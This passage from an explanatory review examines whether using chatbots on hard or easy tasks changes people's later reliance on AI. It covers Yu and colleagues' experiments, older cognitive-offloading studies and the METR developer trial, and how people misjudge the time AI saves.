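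The published table allows a rough calculation of what that comparison would need. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The standard error here is 0.29 with about 118 people per group, and it shrinks with the square root of the group size. If the true difference is 0.46:

people needed per group ≈ 118 × (2.8 × 0.29 ÷ 0.46)² ≈ 370

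That is about three times the actual number. With 118 per group, the chance of detecting a true difference of 0.46 was only about 35%, and lower still after correcting for ten comparisons. With that correction, the study would need about 625 per group.

The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.81 or more in log-odds (an odds ratio of 2.3). That is about as large as the effect of using AI rather than working alone on hard tasks. So the experiment would probably have found no significant difference even if AI help on easy tasks raises later use moderately more than help on hard tasks.

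Even 370 people per group may be too few, because the calculation assumes that the true difference equals the estimate, and an estimate this uncertain could be twice the true value. If the true difference is 0.23, the experiment would need about 1,500 people per group.

### What the result means for the four ideas

The idea that help on hard tasks teaches people AI's value fits the results worst. It predicts more AI use after hard tasks with AI, but the estimate was for less. The idea could still hold for hard test tasks, which Yu and colleagues did not study and where the effect should be largest. Someone who has just seen a chatbot add seven numbers may well ignore it for 27 + 56 but use it again for the next long sum.

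All the results in the tables are consistent, within the margin of error, with the simplest explanation, which is that later AI use depends only on whether people did the earlier tasks with AI or alone. The direction of the differences also fits two other explanations, that easy tasks make AI the default and that doing hard tasks alone drives people to AI. People who had done hard tasks alone did use AI slightly more than people who had done easy tasks alone, but the odds ratio is 1.2 with an interval from 0.7 to 2.3, which provides almost no information.

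Outside an experiment, difficulty could also affect later AI use indirectly, because people choose AI more often on hard tasks and using it makes them more likely to use it next time. In the first study, the gap in AI use between hard and easy tasks was 19 percentage points. In the third, AI exposure raised later use by about 17 points. If both figures carried over to everyday life, a person who had just faced hard tasks would be about 3 points more likely to use AI on the next easy one (0.19 × 17), even if AI help had the same effect on hard and easy tasks. If AI help on easy tasks has the stronger effect, the difference shrinks to about 1 point. The indirect effect therefore seems small for tasks like these, though the calculation assumes that chosen use has the same effect as required use, which nobody has shown.

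Data from Yu and colleagues' first study could test this more directly. They randomly assigned each of four successive tasks to be easy or hard, so the data would show whether people used AI more on a task after a hard one. They emphasise results about the difficulty of the current task, but their data and code are available.

### Hard tasks may not have felt hard with a chatbot

The comparison has another weakness, which more participants would not fix. Adding seven numbers with a chatbot can take almost the same work as adding two, because either way the person pastes in a question and copies out the answer. In the second study, where Yu and colleagues assigned some people to use AI, more than 81% of the conversations consisted of a single prompt and reply. The hard and easy tasks may therefore have differed much less for people who used AI than for people who worked alone. If so, a small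 effect of difficulty would be expected and would not show that people are insensitive to how much AI has helped them.

People in the AI groups also could not see directly how much the chatbot had helped. They found out how long each task took with AI but had to guess how long it would have taken alone. To learn AI's value from experience, people would need to do similar tasks with and without it, and no group in this experiment did. Even so, people who had used AI were less inclined than the others to agree that working alone was faster.

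AI help on a hard task can also be a nuisance. In the second study, one participant split the seven-number sum across three prompts, starting with 672 + 328. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same team, reports a worse case. On a logic problem that involved constructing an argument with the same form as an example, people took almost two minutes longer with AI than alone, because GPT-4o's replies were long and hard to follow. One participant told it that "this is getting a bit abstruse." The third study did not use that problem, but AI may have slowed people down to a lesser degree on some of its hard tasks. Of the twelve hard tasks in the second study, AI saved people time on five and slowed them down on at least two.

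The chatbot generated its answers live, so they could be wrong. If it made mistakes, it probably made more on the hard versions, which would have given people in that group more reason to avoid it afterwards. The estimate for hard tasks with AI therefore combines the effect of getting help on something hard with the effect of the quality of that help.

### Other limits

Even the hard tasks are short, so the experiment does not show how people use AI after much harder ones. Someone who used AI to get through a day's work on a tax return may come away with a much stronger impression of AI than someone who used it to find five synonyms.

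Counting a single prompt as use could also hide an effect of difficulty. If people learned from hard tasks to hand the whole task to AI, and from easy tasks to check their own answers with it, the percentage who used AI could still be the same in both groups.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a lasting change from inertia, because the test tasks came straight after the exposure tasks. Participants who had just been told to use a chatbot twice may also have reasonably assumed that the researchers approved of it, and felt freer to use it on the next task. That would raise later use after both hard and easy tasks, and could make the effect of mode look larger than it would be among people who had chosen to use AI themselves.

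The participants were also paid for an online survey, and their answers had few consequences for them. This cannot explain the gaps between groups, because participants were randomly assigned to the five groups, but it may affect the size of the gaps. People who want to finish quickly have a reason to care about time, and people who care little about the result have less reason to reconsider a method that seems to work.

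### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The companion paper by Yu and colleagues, a separate study of 1,237 people, compares how long people expect tasks to take with how long they actually take. Its discussion describes a feedback loop in which using AI distorts people's beliefs about it, which leads them to use it more. But the study cannot confirm the carryover, because it did not assign people a way of working first and then let them choose freely.

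*Choosing Challenge* (Kuruvila, Serra-Garcia and Song, 2025), a trial registered with the American Economic Association, is the closest thing to a second test. In its first phase, participants are randomly assigned to answer easy or difficult questions, with or without access to a chatbot, the same four combinations as in Yu and colleagues' exposure groups. The researchers plan to recruit 100 MBA students and 800 to 1,100 laboratory participants. That would put about 200 to 275 laboratory participants in each combination, roughly twice as many as Yu and colleagues had.

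In the second phase, however, participants choose between a basic task and a longer or more challenging one, sometimes with AI available and sometimes without. The researchers vary the payment to find out how much people must be paid to accept the harder work. The main outcomes are those choices, the number of correct answers and participants' confidence. The trial could therefore show whether AI help on difficult questions makes people more willing to take on difficult work, but its main outcomes don't include how often they use AI. It runs until the end of December 2026, and the registration lists no results yet.

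## What did studies of notes, reminders and web search find about earlier difficulty?

Before chatbots existed, psychologists ran similar experiments with search engines, reminders, and pencil and paper. Like Yu and colleagues, they found that people who have used an aid tend to keep using it. Some also found that people used the aid more after hard tasks than after easy ones, which Yu and colleagues did not find for AI. But in those experiments, people chose whether to use the aid on the earlier tasks and used it more on the hard ones, so the later difference may come from the extra use rather than from the difficulty.

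### Searching the web after hard questions

Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin tested whether looking up some answers on the web makes people more likely to look up others. Two groups answered difficult trivia questions, such as who was king of England during the American Revolution. One group had to use Google and the other had to rely on memory. Everyone then answered easier questions, such as what a baby goat is called, by either method. According to the publisher's press release, *How the Internet is increasingly taking over human memory* (Cision), people who had used Google were significantly more likely to use it again, and they turned to it sooner. In that group, 30% did not try to answer a single easy question from memory.

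The effect persisted when searching was inconvenient, so convenience alone doesn't explain it. UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are* describes one version in which people had to get up from a sofa and search on an old, slow iPod touch. But people were more accurate when they searched, so those who kept using Google were not necessarily choosing badly.

Everyone in this study began with hard questions, so it cannot show whether searching for answers to easy questions would have had a smaller or larger effect. The people who relied on memory had just struggled with hard questions, yet they later used Google less than the people who had been searching. If the struggle itself made them more inclined to search, that effect was weaker than the effect of having already searched.

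*Online searching can lead to internet fixation without reducing metacognitive confidence* (2026) reports four experiments that replicated the carryover found in the original study, which *Memory* published online in 2016. Searching for information on one topic also made people more likely to search on a different topic. This resembles the AI experiment, in which nobody did the same kind of task twice. The experiments gave no sign that people searched more because they had lost confidence in their own knowledge.

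*Short-term Internet search using makes people rely on search engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) studied a longer period of searching. University students spent more than an hour a day for six days looking up answers to 80 questions a day. Before and after this training, they tried to recall, in a brain scanner, answers they had looked up earlier that day. The researchers mixed in ten questions the students had never seen, and afterwards asked how strongly these had made them want to search. Among the 31 students who finished, out of 40 who started, the average rating rose from 3.66 before the training to 4.48 after it.

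The researchers' evidence is much weaker than their conclusion that six days of searching can make people dependent on search engines. Every student did the training, so the ratings might have risen only because students were taking the test for a second time or had guessed what the researchers expected. The paper gives a standardised effect size of 1.68, but the 0.82 rise in ratings is only about 0.6 of the standard deviations it reports. The researchers measured an urge to search, not whether students searched more, and they did not vary the difficulty of the training questions.

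### Reminders

Chiara Scarampi and Sam Gilbert ran a similar experiment with reminders. In the usual version of this task, people drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but must remember to drag certain circles to another side. They can keep the instruction in mind, or set a reminder by immediately moving the circle next to the correct side. Scarampi and Gilbert first made some people set reminders and others rely on memory, then let everyone choose. Gilbert and colleagues report in their review that people tended to continue with the method they had been required to use.

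Armitage, Jones and Redshaw (2025) point out in *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload* that this carryover happened even when people had only one thing to remember instead of five. A reminder is much less useful for one item than for five, so the carryover extended to cases where people had little need of it. However, the two groups differed in the method they had to use, not in how hard the first part was.

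### Practising with long or short lists

Chiappe and colleagues varied the difficulty of the earlier tasks directly. Their 158 students heard letters at one-second intervals and then typed them in order. They began with nine practice trials, which had two, four or six letters in the easy version and six, eight or ten in the hard version. They then did 30 main trials, six at each of five lengths from two to ten letters. In both the practice and main trials, they could write the letters down as they heard them.

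The table shows the average number of main trials, out of six, on which students wrote the letters down.

| Letters to remember | After easy practice | After hard practice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 2.96 |
| 6 | 4.64 | 4.73 |
| 8 | 5.67 | 5.61 |
| 10 | 5.83 | 5.84 |

After hard practice, students wrote down two-letter sets about two and a half times as often as after easy practice, and four-letter sets about twice as often. There was no difference for longer sets.

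The extra writing made little difference to accuracy. When the students had the option of writing, they reported 99% of the letters correctly in sets of two and 91% in sets of four. When they later had to do the task without writing, they scored 97% and 92%. So writing down a short set was mostly over-reliance, although it may have saved some mental effort.

A minority of students produced much of the difference. After hard practice, 24% wrote on all 30 main trials, compared with 6% after easy practice. For two-letter sets, these students add 1.44 (0.24 × 6) to the hard-practice average and 0.36 (0.06 × 6) to the easy-practice average, which accounts for 1.08 of the total gap of 1.24. The remaining students averaged about 0.8 after hard practice and 0.5 after easy practice. They differed more on four-letter sets, averaging about 2.0 and 1.1.

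Chiappe and colleagues attribute the result to perseveration. They considered whether hard practice had instead made writing easier, since students who had done it were more used to listening and writing at the same time. But those students did not expect writing to take less effort than students who had easy practice did. They expected to write more often, rating this 6.24 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.99 after easy practice.

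The screen showed the length of each set before it began, so a student who wrote down two letters knew there would be only two. Thinking that all the sets would be long can therefore explain at most part of why students expected to write more.

Familiarity is a more serious alternative explanation. Students in the easy version had practised with two and four letters and could have discovered that they didn't need the pencil. Students in the hard version first met these short sets in the main trials. Both groups had practised with six letters, and at that length they behaved almost identically, writing on a little under 80% of trials, which left room for a difference. The experiment may therefore show that people use an aid more on tasks they haven't yet tried without it.

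If so, we might expect the gap between the two groups to shrink as students got used to short sets. Students did write down short sets less often in the second half of the main trials, but the gap did not shrink measurably. A student who writes down every set doesn't find out how well they would do without notes.

### Marking easy maps after hard ones

*Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study of route planning that found a similar pattern in a more complex task. Participants planned the shortest route between places on a map, visiting some of them in a required order. Some participants could use a pen. They marked the start and finish, highlighted the places to visit, noted the order or traced part of the route.

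People used more of these techniques on hard maps, and having the pen improved their routes only on those maps. Yet they also marked easy maps, especially when they had done the hard ones first. As with the two-letter sets, people kept using an aid on tasks where it didn't measurably improve their results.

However, people who do the easy maps second have also had more practice planning routes and more time to learn what the pen is useful for. To isolate the effect of earlier difficulty, the researchers would need to compare people who did easy maps after hard maps with people who did easy maps after other easy maps.

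### Difficulty or amount of use?

Both experiments also leave it unclear whether earlier difficulty itself matters. In the letter experiment, students wrote on an average of 8.08 of the nine practice trials in the hard version and 2.92 in the easy version. Either the difficulty of the hard practice or writing nearly three times as often during it could have made them write more later.

If each time people wrote something down they became slightly more likely to do so again, however many letters there were, students would write more after hard practice because people tend to write down long sets. Difficulty would then affect later writing only by making students write more during practice.

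Students in the hard version wrote things down on about five more practice trials than the others. That difference is probably large enough to explain why they later wrote down two-letter sets on 34% of trials instead of 13%, a difference of 21 percentage points. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, just two tasks with AI raised later use by about 17 points. The two effects are similar in size, though the tasks and aids are too different for a precise comparison.

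Two other experiments that Chiappe and colleagues describe are consistent with this explanation. In one, by Patrick and colleagues, people copied a pattern that they could see only by opening a window on the screen. During training, some of them had to wait each time they opened it. After the delay was removed, they still relied more on memory than people who had never had to wait. The delay made the aid slower without making the pattern harder, so it seems that a change in how much people use an aid can carry over by itself.

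In the other experiment, Weis and Kunde had people compare rotated shapes by turning them either in their heads or with a physical control. Difficult practice encouraged people to use the control, and they continued to prefer it on later trials designed so that both methods worked equally well. People who had easy practice did not persist with one method in the same way. As in the letter experiment, people who had difficult practice also used the aid more during that practice.

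Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring people in the AI groups to prompt the chatbot on both exposure tasks, hard or easy, so everyone in those groups used AI on the same number of tasks. People who had done hard tasks did not use AI more afterwards than people who had done easy ones, and may have used it less. These results fit with the letter experiment if hard tasks raise later reliance mainly by leading people to use the aid more often during those tasks.

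This is a plausible reading, but other differences between the experiments could also explain the results. Students in the letter experiment had nine practice trials, while people in the AI experiment had only two exposure tasks. The students also chose to write letters down, whereas the AI experiment required people to prompt a chatbot. A student who starts writing after losing track of eight letters has learned something about the limits of their memory, but someone who uses a chatbot because they have to may not learn this. If that lesson is what carries over to later tasks, requiring people to use the aid would remove the effect of difficulty that the researchers want to measure.

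A direct test would repeat the letter experiment but require some students to write on every practice trial and others to write on none, with both long and short sets. Reanalysing the existing data by comparing students who wrote equally often in practice would not be enough. A student who wrote on eight of the nine easy trials must have written down mostly sets of two and four letters, and was probably keener on writing from the start than a student who wrote on eight of the nine hard trials.

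If difficulty acts through amount of use, its effect outside the laboratory will depend on how much more people use the aid on hard tasks. In the short tasks that Yu and colleagues studied, that difference was 19 percentage points, and the estimated indirect effect on later use was only about 3 points. In the letter experiment, students wrote on 90% of the hard practice trials and 32% of the easy ones, a gap of 57 points. A long run of work that someone can barely manage alone may be more like the hard letter practice than like Yu and colleagues' two one-minute tasks.

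### Struggling without the aid

Hard tasks could also increase reliance by making people less confident. In the reminder experiment described by Gilbert and colleagues, easier practice raised people's confidence, and those who became more confident relied less on reminders. The experiment also varied the feedback, which was always truthful but presented the same performance either as excellent or as leaving room for improvement. Positive feedback raised confidence too, but neither it nor easier practice made people more accurate.

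The feedback on people's performance suggests that they did the practice trials from memory. If so, extra use of the aid during practice can't explain this result, and the result supports the idea that hard work alone makes people turn to an aid. But feedback also changed people's confidence, so the link between confidence and reminders doesn't show how much of the change came from the difficulty of the practice. Confidence also wasn't the only influence, because people who had easy practice and positive feedback set more reminders than was optimal even though they were overconfident in their memory.

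A better-known claim, that hard questions prime people to think about computers, has not held up well. *Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) based it on an experiment in which people answered easy or hard trivia questions from memory, then pressed a key to show whether a word was red or blue. After hard questions, they responded more slowly to words such as "Google" than to unrelated words. The researchers took this to mean that people were already thinking about the internet, so the meaning of the word distracted them from its colour.

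Two attempts to replicate this have failed. In 2018, Camerer and colleagues published a replication with 234 people and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that they had shown words more than once, used outdated computer terms, and changed how people had to hold a number in memory during the task. Hesselmann therefore used new words, showed each word only once, and gave people a new six-digit number to remember before every word (*No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions*, 2020).

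Hesselmann tested 117 people and analysed results from the 89 aged 44 or under. After hard questions, they took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to other words. After easy questions, they took 901 and 830 milliseconds. Any slowdown for internet words therefore appeared after the easy questions. The data were about five times as probable if difficulty had no effect as if it had one.

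After these replications, the original result is no longer good evidence that hard questions automatically make people think of the internet. Struggling with hard questions could still affect how often people search, because someone could open a search engine more readily after a difficult question without being any slower to name the colour of the word "Google".

### When using an aid makes people more selective

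In one study, Armitage and colleagues found that making children use an aid on every task did not lead them to use it more when it was pointless. They gave 128 children aged six to nine a sheet showing 16 stick figures, placed upside down on a turntable. On some trials, the children had to count the figures with blue faces, which is just as easy upside down. On others, they had to count the figures with their arms pointing up, which is harder unless they turned the sheet around.

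In the first eight trials, half of the children had to turn the sheet every time, even to count blue faces, and the other half were not allowed to turn it at all. In the next eight, both groups could choose whether to turn it. If children simply repeated what they had done before, those who had been made to turn the sheet should have turned it more on both kinds of trial.

Children aged eight and nine who had earlier been made to turn the sheet were more likely to turn it when counting arms, with odds nearly eight times those of children who had not been allowed to turn it. They turned it no more often when counting blue faces. Among children aged six and seven, the earlier requirement made no detectable difference on either kind of trial.

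Armitage and colleagues suggest that the older children had learned from experience where turning the sheet helped. During the first eight trials, children with an upright sheet counted arms about 3.4 seconds faster than children with an upside-down one, but both groups took the same time to count blue faces. Children who had never turned the sheet had to work this out for themselves. The younger children may have noticed the same thing but been less able to act on it.

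However, turning the sheet did not improve the children's performance overall. Their counts were not significantly more accurate, and when they could choose, the time they spent turning the sheet offset the time they saved by counting faster on arms trials. The older children seem to have become better at judging when the aid would save them mental effort. When free to choose, those who had been made to turn the sheet turned it more in total than those who had not been allowed to. Completely pointless turns were the only kind that was no more common.

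People may be better at dropping an aid that is obviously useless than one that helps a little, which may explain some of the difference from the studies of adults. Turning the sheet to count blue faces has no benefit and takes about two and a half seconds, while setting a reminder for one item or looking up an easy answer can still prevent a mistake.

The study had no group that started with a free choice, so the results don't rule out that children who had been forbidden to turn the sheet remained reluctant to do so, even though the experimenter kept reminding them that they could. The evidence that the effect depends on age and kind of trial is weaker than the published p-value (below 0.001) suggests. That test appears to include the general tendency of older children to be more selective, whatever they had done earlier. This tendency accounts for about 22.7 of the test statistic of 26.2,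 and the remaining 3.5 would give a p-value of about 0.17. The evidence for a difference between the older children's groups on arms trials is stronger (p = 0.005 after correction).

Every child did both kinds of trial, so the experiment did not vary how hard the earlier tasks were. But this mixture may be why the older children became selective. A child who turned the sheet for both arms and blue faces could notice that it helped with only one. The "easy" practice in the letter experiment also mixed sets of two letters, which nobody needs to write down, with sets of six, which most people do. Students who had that practice were later more selective about writing letters down, and Chiappe and colleagues recommend training people on the full range of conditions they will face. Yu and colleagues gave each person either two hard or two easy exposure tasks, so their experiment cannot show whether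 a mixture would make people more selective in using AI.

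## Do people misjudge the time and effort that AI saves?

People greatly overestimate how much time AI saves on short tasks, and somewhat overestimate how much effort it saves. This could explain why people who have just used a chatbot on an easy task keep using it. If they don't notice how long the chatbot takes, they can't learn that working alone is quicker. The overestimate of time saved is well documented, but there is much less evidence that it makes people keep using AI.

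### What people expected and what happened

In their second study, Yu and colleagues compared the predictions of 600 people with the results of 1,001 people who did the tasks. The first group read a task and estimated how much time and effort it would take, both alone and with help. For some, the help was from AI, and for others it was from "another participant", whom the researchers described as highly intelligent.

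The researchers randomly assigned the people doing the tasks to work alone or with GPT-4o. Those with GPT-4o had to prompt it at least once. A hidden timer recorded how long each task took. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how demanding the task was, how rushed they felt, how well they had done, how hard they had worked, and how insecure or stressed they had been. The effort score is the average of these five ratings.

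Yu and colleagues define two illusions. The speedup illusion occurs when people predict a larger time saving than AI delivers:

predicted time alone − predicted time with AI > actual time alone − actual time with AI

The offloading illusion is the same inequality with effort in place of time.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
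| **Time saved by AI** | **55.7 seconds** | **7.5 seconds** |
| Effort alone (1 to 7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI (1 to 7) | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| **Effort saved by AI** | **0.90** | **0.62** |

People overestimated the time AI saved by about 48 seconds, mostly because they underestimated how long the task takes with AI by almost 43 seconds. They overestimated how long it takes alone by only about 5 seconds. The actual saving was too small to distinguish from zero.

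The paper's text has one of the supporting inequalities backwards, with the predicted time with AI greater than the actual time. In the published numbers and the rest of the argument, the predicted time is shorter.

The pattern reverses for effort. People correctly predicted how much effort a task would take with AI but overestimated the effort of doing it alone. Using the chatbot was more mentally demanding than they expected (by 0.18 points), but it also left them feeling less insecure and more successful than they expected. These smaller errors cancelled out in the overall prediction for AI.

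As in the first study, these are averages over groups of mostly different people (307 took part in both halves), so they don't show that any individual judges their own speed well. They also hide differences between kinds of task. For example, people overestimated their own time on writing tasks by about 22 seconds.

The way the researchers asked for predictions may also have enlarged the gap. Each person who made predictions estimated a task's time both with and without AI, which invites comparison, while each person who did the tasks worked in only one way. But Yu and colleagues found the same basic result with a different sample in their companion study, where tasks took 58 seconds longer with AI than people predicted, while predictions for working without AI were off by less than 3 seconds.

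### Where the time goes

People spend hardly any of their time with AI waiting for it to reply. In the companion study, GPT-4o took an average of 2.9 seconds to reply, so instant replies would barely have changed the results.

In the second study, Yu and colleagues found that people spent the rest of the time prompting (48.7 seconds on average) and dealing with the response (37.6 seconds). They conclude that the friction of using a chat window outweighs its benefits on trivial tasks.

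In the companion paper, "prompting" time runs from the chatbot's first message to the user's last prompt. That seems to include reading the task, which people working alone also have to do, and reading earlier replies in a longer conversation. The time after the last reply includes writing or pasting in the final answer. Therefore, not all of the 48.7 seconds is extra time added by the chatbot.

In the second study, 41% of prompts were task instructions pasted directly into the chat window. People who copied the instructions took 66.2 seconds on average, compared with 102.0 seconds for people who wrote their own prompts. Even those who copied took over 20 seconds longer than the average predicted time with AI. Because people chose whether to copy, the 36-second difference may partly reflect other differences between the two groups. In the companion study, copying made no significant difference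 to time.

Whether the chatbot saves time overall depends on how much work it replaces. It saved 89 seconds on writing a five-sentence product review and 81 on rewriting a long, clumsy passage, because typing or editing that much text is slow. It saved 37 seconds on summarising the longer passage and 23 on the shorter one. But it added 35 seconds to naming the colour that black and white make when mixed, and 31 to naming an Olympic medallist.

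Most of the tasks that AI sped up were among the harder versions, but difficulty was not the only factor. The chatbot slowed people down by about 41 seconds on the mixture of six colours, even more than on the mixture of two. The answer is a single word, so the chatbot saves almost no typing, and people may not trust its first reply.

### Is the illusion larger on easy tasks?

On easy tasks, AI slowed people down by an average of 10 seconds, though they had predicted it would save time. On difficult tasks, it saved them about 22 seconds, judging from the published averages, which was less than they had predicted.

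Yu and colleagues describe the miscalibration as particularly severe on easy tasks. This is true in the sense that it can lead people to choose the slower method on those tasks. But their published analysis can't show that the miscalibration is larger in seconds on easy tasks, because the statistical model assumes it is the same size at both levels of difficulty.

The model lets the general level of the predictions vary with difficulty but keeps the gap between predicted and actual savings fixed, as the published figures show. On easy tasks, the model estimates that people underestimated the time with AI by 39.4 seconds and overestimated the time alone by 8.9, so they overestimated the savings by 48.3 seconds. On difficult tasks, it estimates that they underestimated the time with AI by 46.6 seconds, and the overall averages imply that they overestimated the time alone by about 1.8. The total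 is 48.4 seconds, which is the same apart from rounding. For effort, the gap is also constant, at 0.28 for both difficulty levels and all four kinds of task.

The conclusion that people slightly overestimate their own time on easy tasks depends on the same assumption. Comparing predicted and actual savings separately for easy and difficult tasks would show whether the illusion changes with difficulty, and the data already exist.

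### Why people expect such large savings

In the companion paper, Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time. AI reduced the effort score by 0.61 points in that study but saved time only on difficult tasks. For example, 70 seconds of pasting and reading may feel shorter than 60 seconds of thinking.

This is plausible, but the second study gives it little direct support. Yu and colleagues asked half of the people to predict effort before time and the other half to predict time before effort. If thinking about effort distorts estimates of time with AI, the order should have changed those estimates, but it had no significant effect on them. People who predicted effort first did give longer estimates for working alone, by about 9 seconds, but the illusion comes mainly from the estimates for AI.

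The researchers also suggest that people leave steps out because they don't have a vivid picture of doing a task with AI. Someone might imagine the two or three seconds before the reply appears but not the half-minute of reading and copying afterwards. This explanation fits the results better because it predicts mistakes about working with AI but not about working alone. Nobody has yet tested it by asking people to predict each step separately.

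A general belief that help makes work faster doesn't fully explain the expectation, because people thought another person's help would save only 11 seconds, cutting the time from 94 seconds to 83. But the researchers never measured how long tasks took with a human helper, so they can't show that the illusion itself is unique to AI. For example, if a human helper actually slowed people down by 30 seconds, they would be overestimating the saving from human help by 41 seconds.

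Different traits predicted who had the illusion and who used AI. People who enjoyed thinking less expected AI to save more time, about 5 seconds more for each point lower on a five-point scale. But in the first study, enjoyment of thinking did not predict AI use. Optimism about AI did, but it did not predict larger expected time savings in the second study.

If the speedup illusion were the main reason people use AI on easy tasks, people with larger illusions should tend to use it more. These comparisons come from different samples and the effect on predictions was small, so they don't rule out a role for the illusion. But they suggest that liking AI leads people to use it for reasons other than expected speed.

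### Is using AI on these tasks inefficient?

Yu and colleagues call AI use inefficient when it saves no meaningful time or effort. By that definition, much of the AI use they observed was not clearly inefficient, because their second study found that AI saves effort. Among people randomly assigned to a method, the effort score was 2.35 for those working alone and 1.76 for those using AI. The reduction was significant on 17 of the 24 tasks, which must include at least five of the easy ones.

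The score also understates the difference in mental work, because it averages in questions about success and stress. On the questions about mental demand and hard work alone, AI reduced ratings by about 0.95 points.

The first and third studies seem to contradict this. In the first, people who used AI reported slightly more effort than people who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99), and the difference was similar in the third. But people in those studies chose whether to use AI, so those who used it may have found the tasks harder. The second study avoids this problem because it assigned people at random, so it is better evidence of how AI affects effort.

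AI may also have improved people's answers. The researchers discarded 4.74% of answers from people working alone and 2.32% from people using AI because they were wrong or showed little effort. In the companion study, Yu and colleagues discarded 6.3% and 4.0%, respectively. These differences are small, and polished AI prose may have looked like effort to the people judging the answers. Still, a user who wants to be sure of a correct answer has some reason to use AI even if it takes longer.

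Whether AI is the better choice on an easy task depends on how much a person dislikes effort. In the cost-benefit calculation, AI adds about 10 seconds to an easy task and saves about 0.59 points of effort, if the average saving also applies to easy tasks. AI is then the better choice for anyone who would spend more than about 17 seconds to avoid a point of effort (10 ÷ 0.59). Nobody knows how many people would. A survey participant paid a fixed amount may prefer to finish sooner, while a tired office worker may prefer to spend the extra time.

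The illusion can still do harm. Someone who uses AI to save time on an easy task is mistaken, and might choose differently if they knew how long using AI takes. But researchers need to know what a person wanted from AI before they can count a use that takes longer as over-reliance.

### Does using AI make the illusion worse?

In their third study, Yu and colleagues argue that AI use and the speedup illusion reinforce each other. They base this partly on what people believed at the end of the experiment.

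After the last test task, participants rated how much they agreed that doing the tasks alone was faster than doing them with AI. People who had done the exposure tasks with AI agreed less than people who had worked alone. The reported difference is 0.34 points on a seven-point scale. The reported coefficient for AI use seems to be half the real gap, and if the same is true here, the difference is about 0.68 points. Doing the exposure tasks with AI did not significantly affect whether people thought that working alone took more effort.

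These beliefs were also associated with whether people used AI on the test tasks. The odds of having used it were about 39% lower for each extra point of agreement that working alone was faster, and about 50% higher for each extra point of agreement that working alone took more effort.

Participants in the third study generally agreed that the easy tasks were quicker to do alone, which is correct on average. People who had used AI were less convinced of this, but that doesn't mean they thought AI was faster, and many of them may still have held the right view. The answers also weren't estimates in seconds, so they can't show how large anyone's mistake was.

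Some of the shift could come from accurate learning. Half of the people in the AI groups had just done hard tasks, where the chatbot often does save time. They may have noticed this and then wrongly assumed it was also true of easy tasks. The main result combines hard and easy exposure tasks, so it does not show how much of the shift came from each. If the shift was as large after easy tasks, people can't simply have been learning from how long the tasks took, because AI tends to be slower on easy tasks.

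A more serious problem for the loop is that people answered the question after choosing whether to use AI. Their belief that AI was faster may have been a result of using it rather than the reason they used it. Someone who has just used a chatbot to add 27 and 56 has a motive to see that choice as sensible.

Extra AI use during the test tasks might explain part of the difference in beliefs. AI exposure raised that use by about 17 percentage points. If using AI on the test tasks made people agree 2 points less that working alone is faster, the extra use would by itself create a difference of about 0.34 points (0.17 × 2) between the exposure groups.

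If changed beliefs about time did come first, they could explain roughly a third of the carryover. Multiplying the effect of exposure on beliefs (0.34) by the association between beliefs and use (0.50) gives 0.17 in log-odds, compared with a whole effect of exposure on AI use of 0.54. The share stays the same if both effects of exposure are half the real gap.

This estimate assumes that beliefs and use are associated only because beliefs influence choices. It is too high if people also adjust their beliefs to justify what they did, but it could be too low if a single question measures beliefs poorly. Either way, it leaves a large part of the carryover unexplained.

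People's own accounts don't show whether they misjudge the time AI saves. Both those who used AI and those who didn't often said they had chosen the quicker method. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that beliefs about time drove people's choices. However, both groups could have been right, since a chatbot may be quicker for someone who struggles to write three sentences but not for a fluent writer. A better test would measure these beliefs between the exposure tasks and the test tasks, although asking about speed might itself change what people choose.

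### Experienced programmers made the same mistake

The short tasks in these studies gave people little chance to learn how long AI takes. Professional programmers who use it for hours have a much better chance, but in one trial they still misjudged it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, followed 16 developers through 246 real tasks on large software projects. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

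Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing the study, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Allowing AI actually increased their time by 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. For a task that takes two hours without AI, this is equivalent to a forecast of 91 minutes, a later estimate of 96 minutes and an actual time of 143 minutes.

The developers predicted fairly accurately which tasks would take longer, both with AI (a correlation of 0.64) and without it (0.59). As in Yu and colleagues' studies, they mainly misjudged how AI would change those times.

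The developers did an average of about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without. Unlike Yu and colleagues' participants, they had experience of both methods, but this apparently wasn't enough to correct their misjudgment. One reason may be that nobody did the same task twice, so a developer who spent three hours fixing a bug with AI could easily conclude that the bug was difficult.

In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking. Waiting took about 4% of their time, as in the much shorter chatbot tasks, and reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9%. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

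The slowdown seemed to be larger on tasks the developers knew well, though the trial was too small to establish this. The pattern resembles the result for easy tasks in Yu and colleagues' second study, since AI helps less when people already know what to do. However, a familiar programming task can still take hours.

Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues considered whether developers knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier, but found the evidence unclear. That would explain why they kept using AI, but not why they thought it had made them faster.

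### Newer AI tools may save more time

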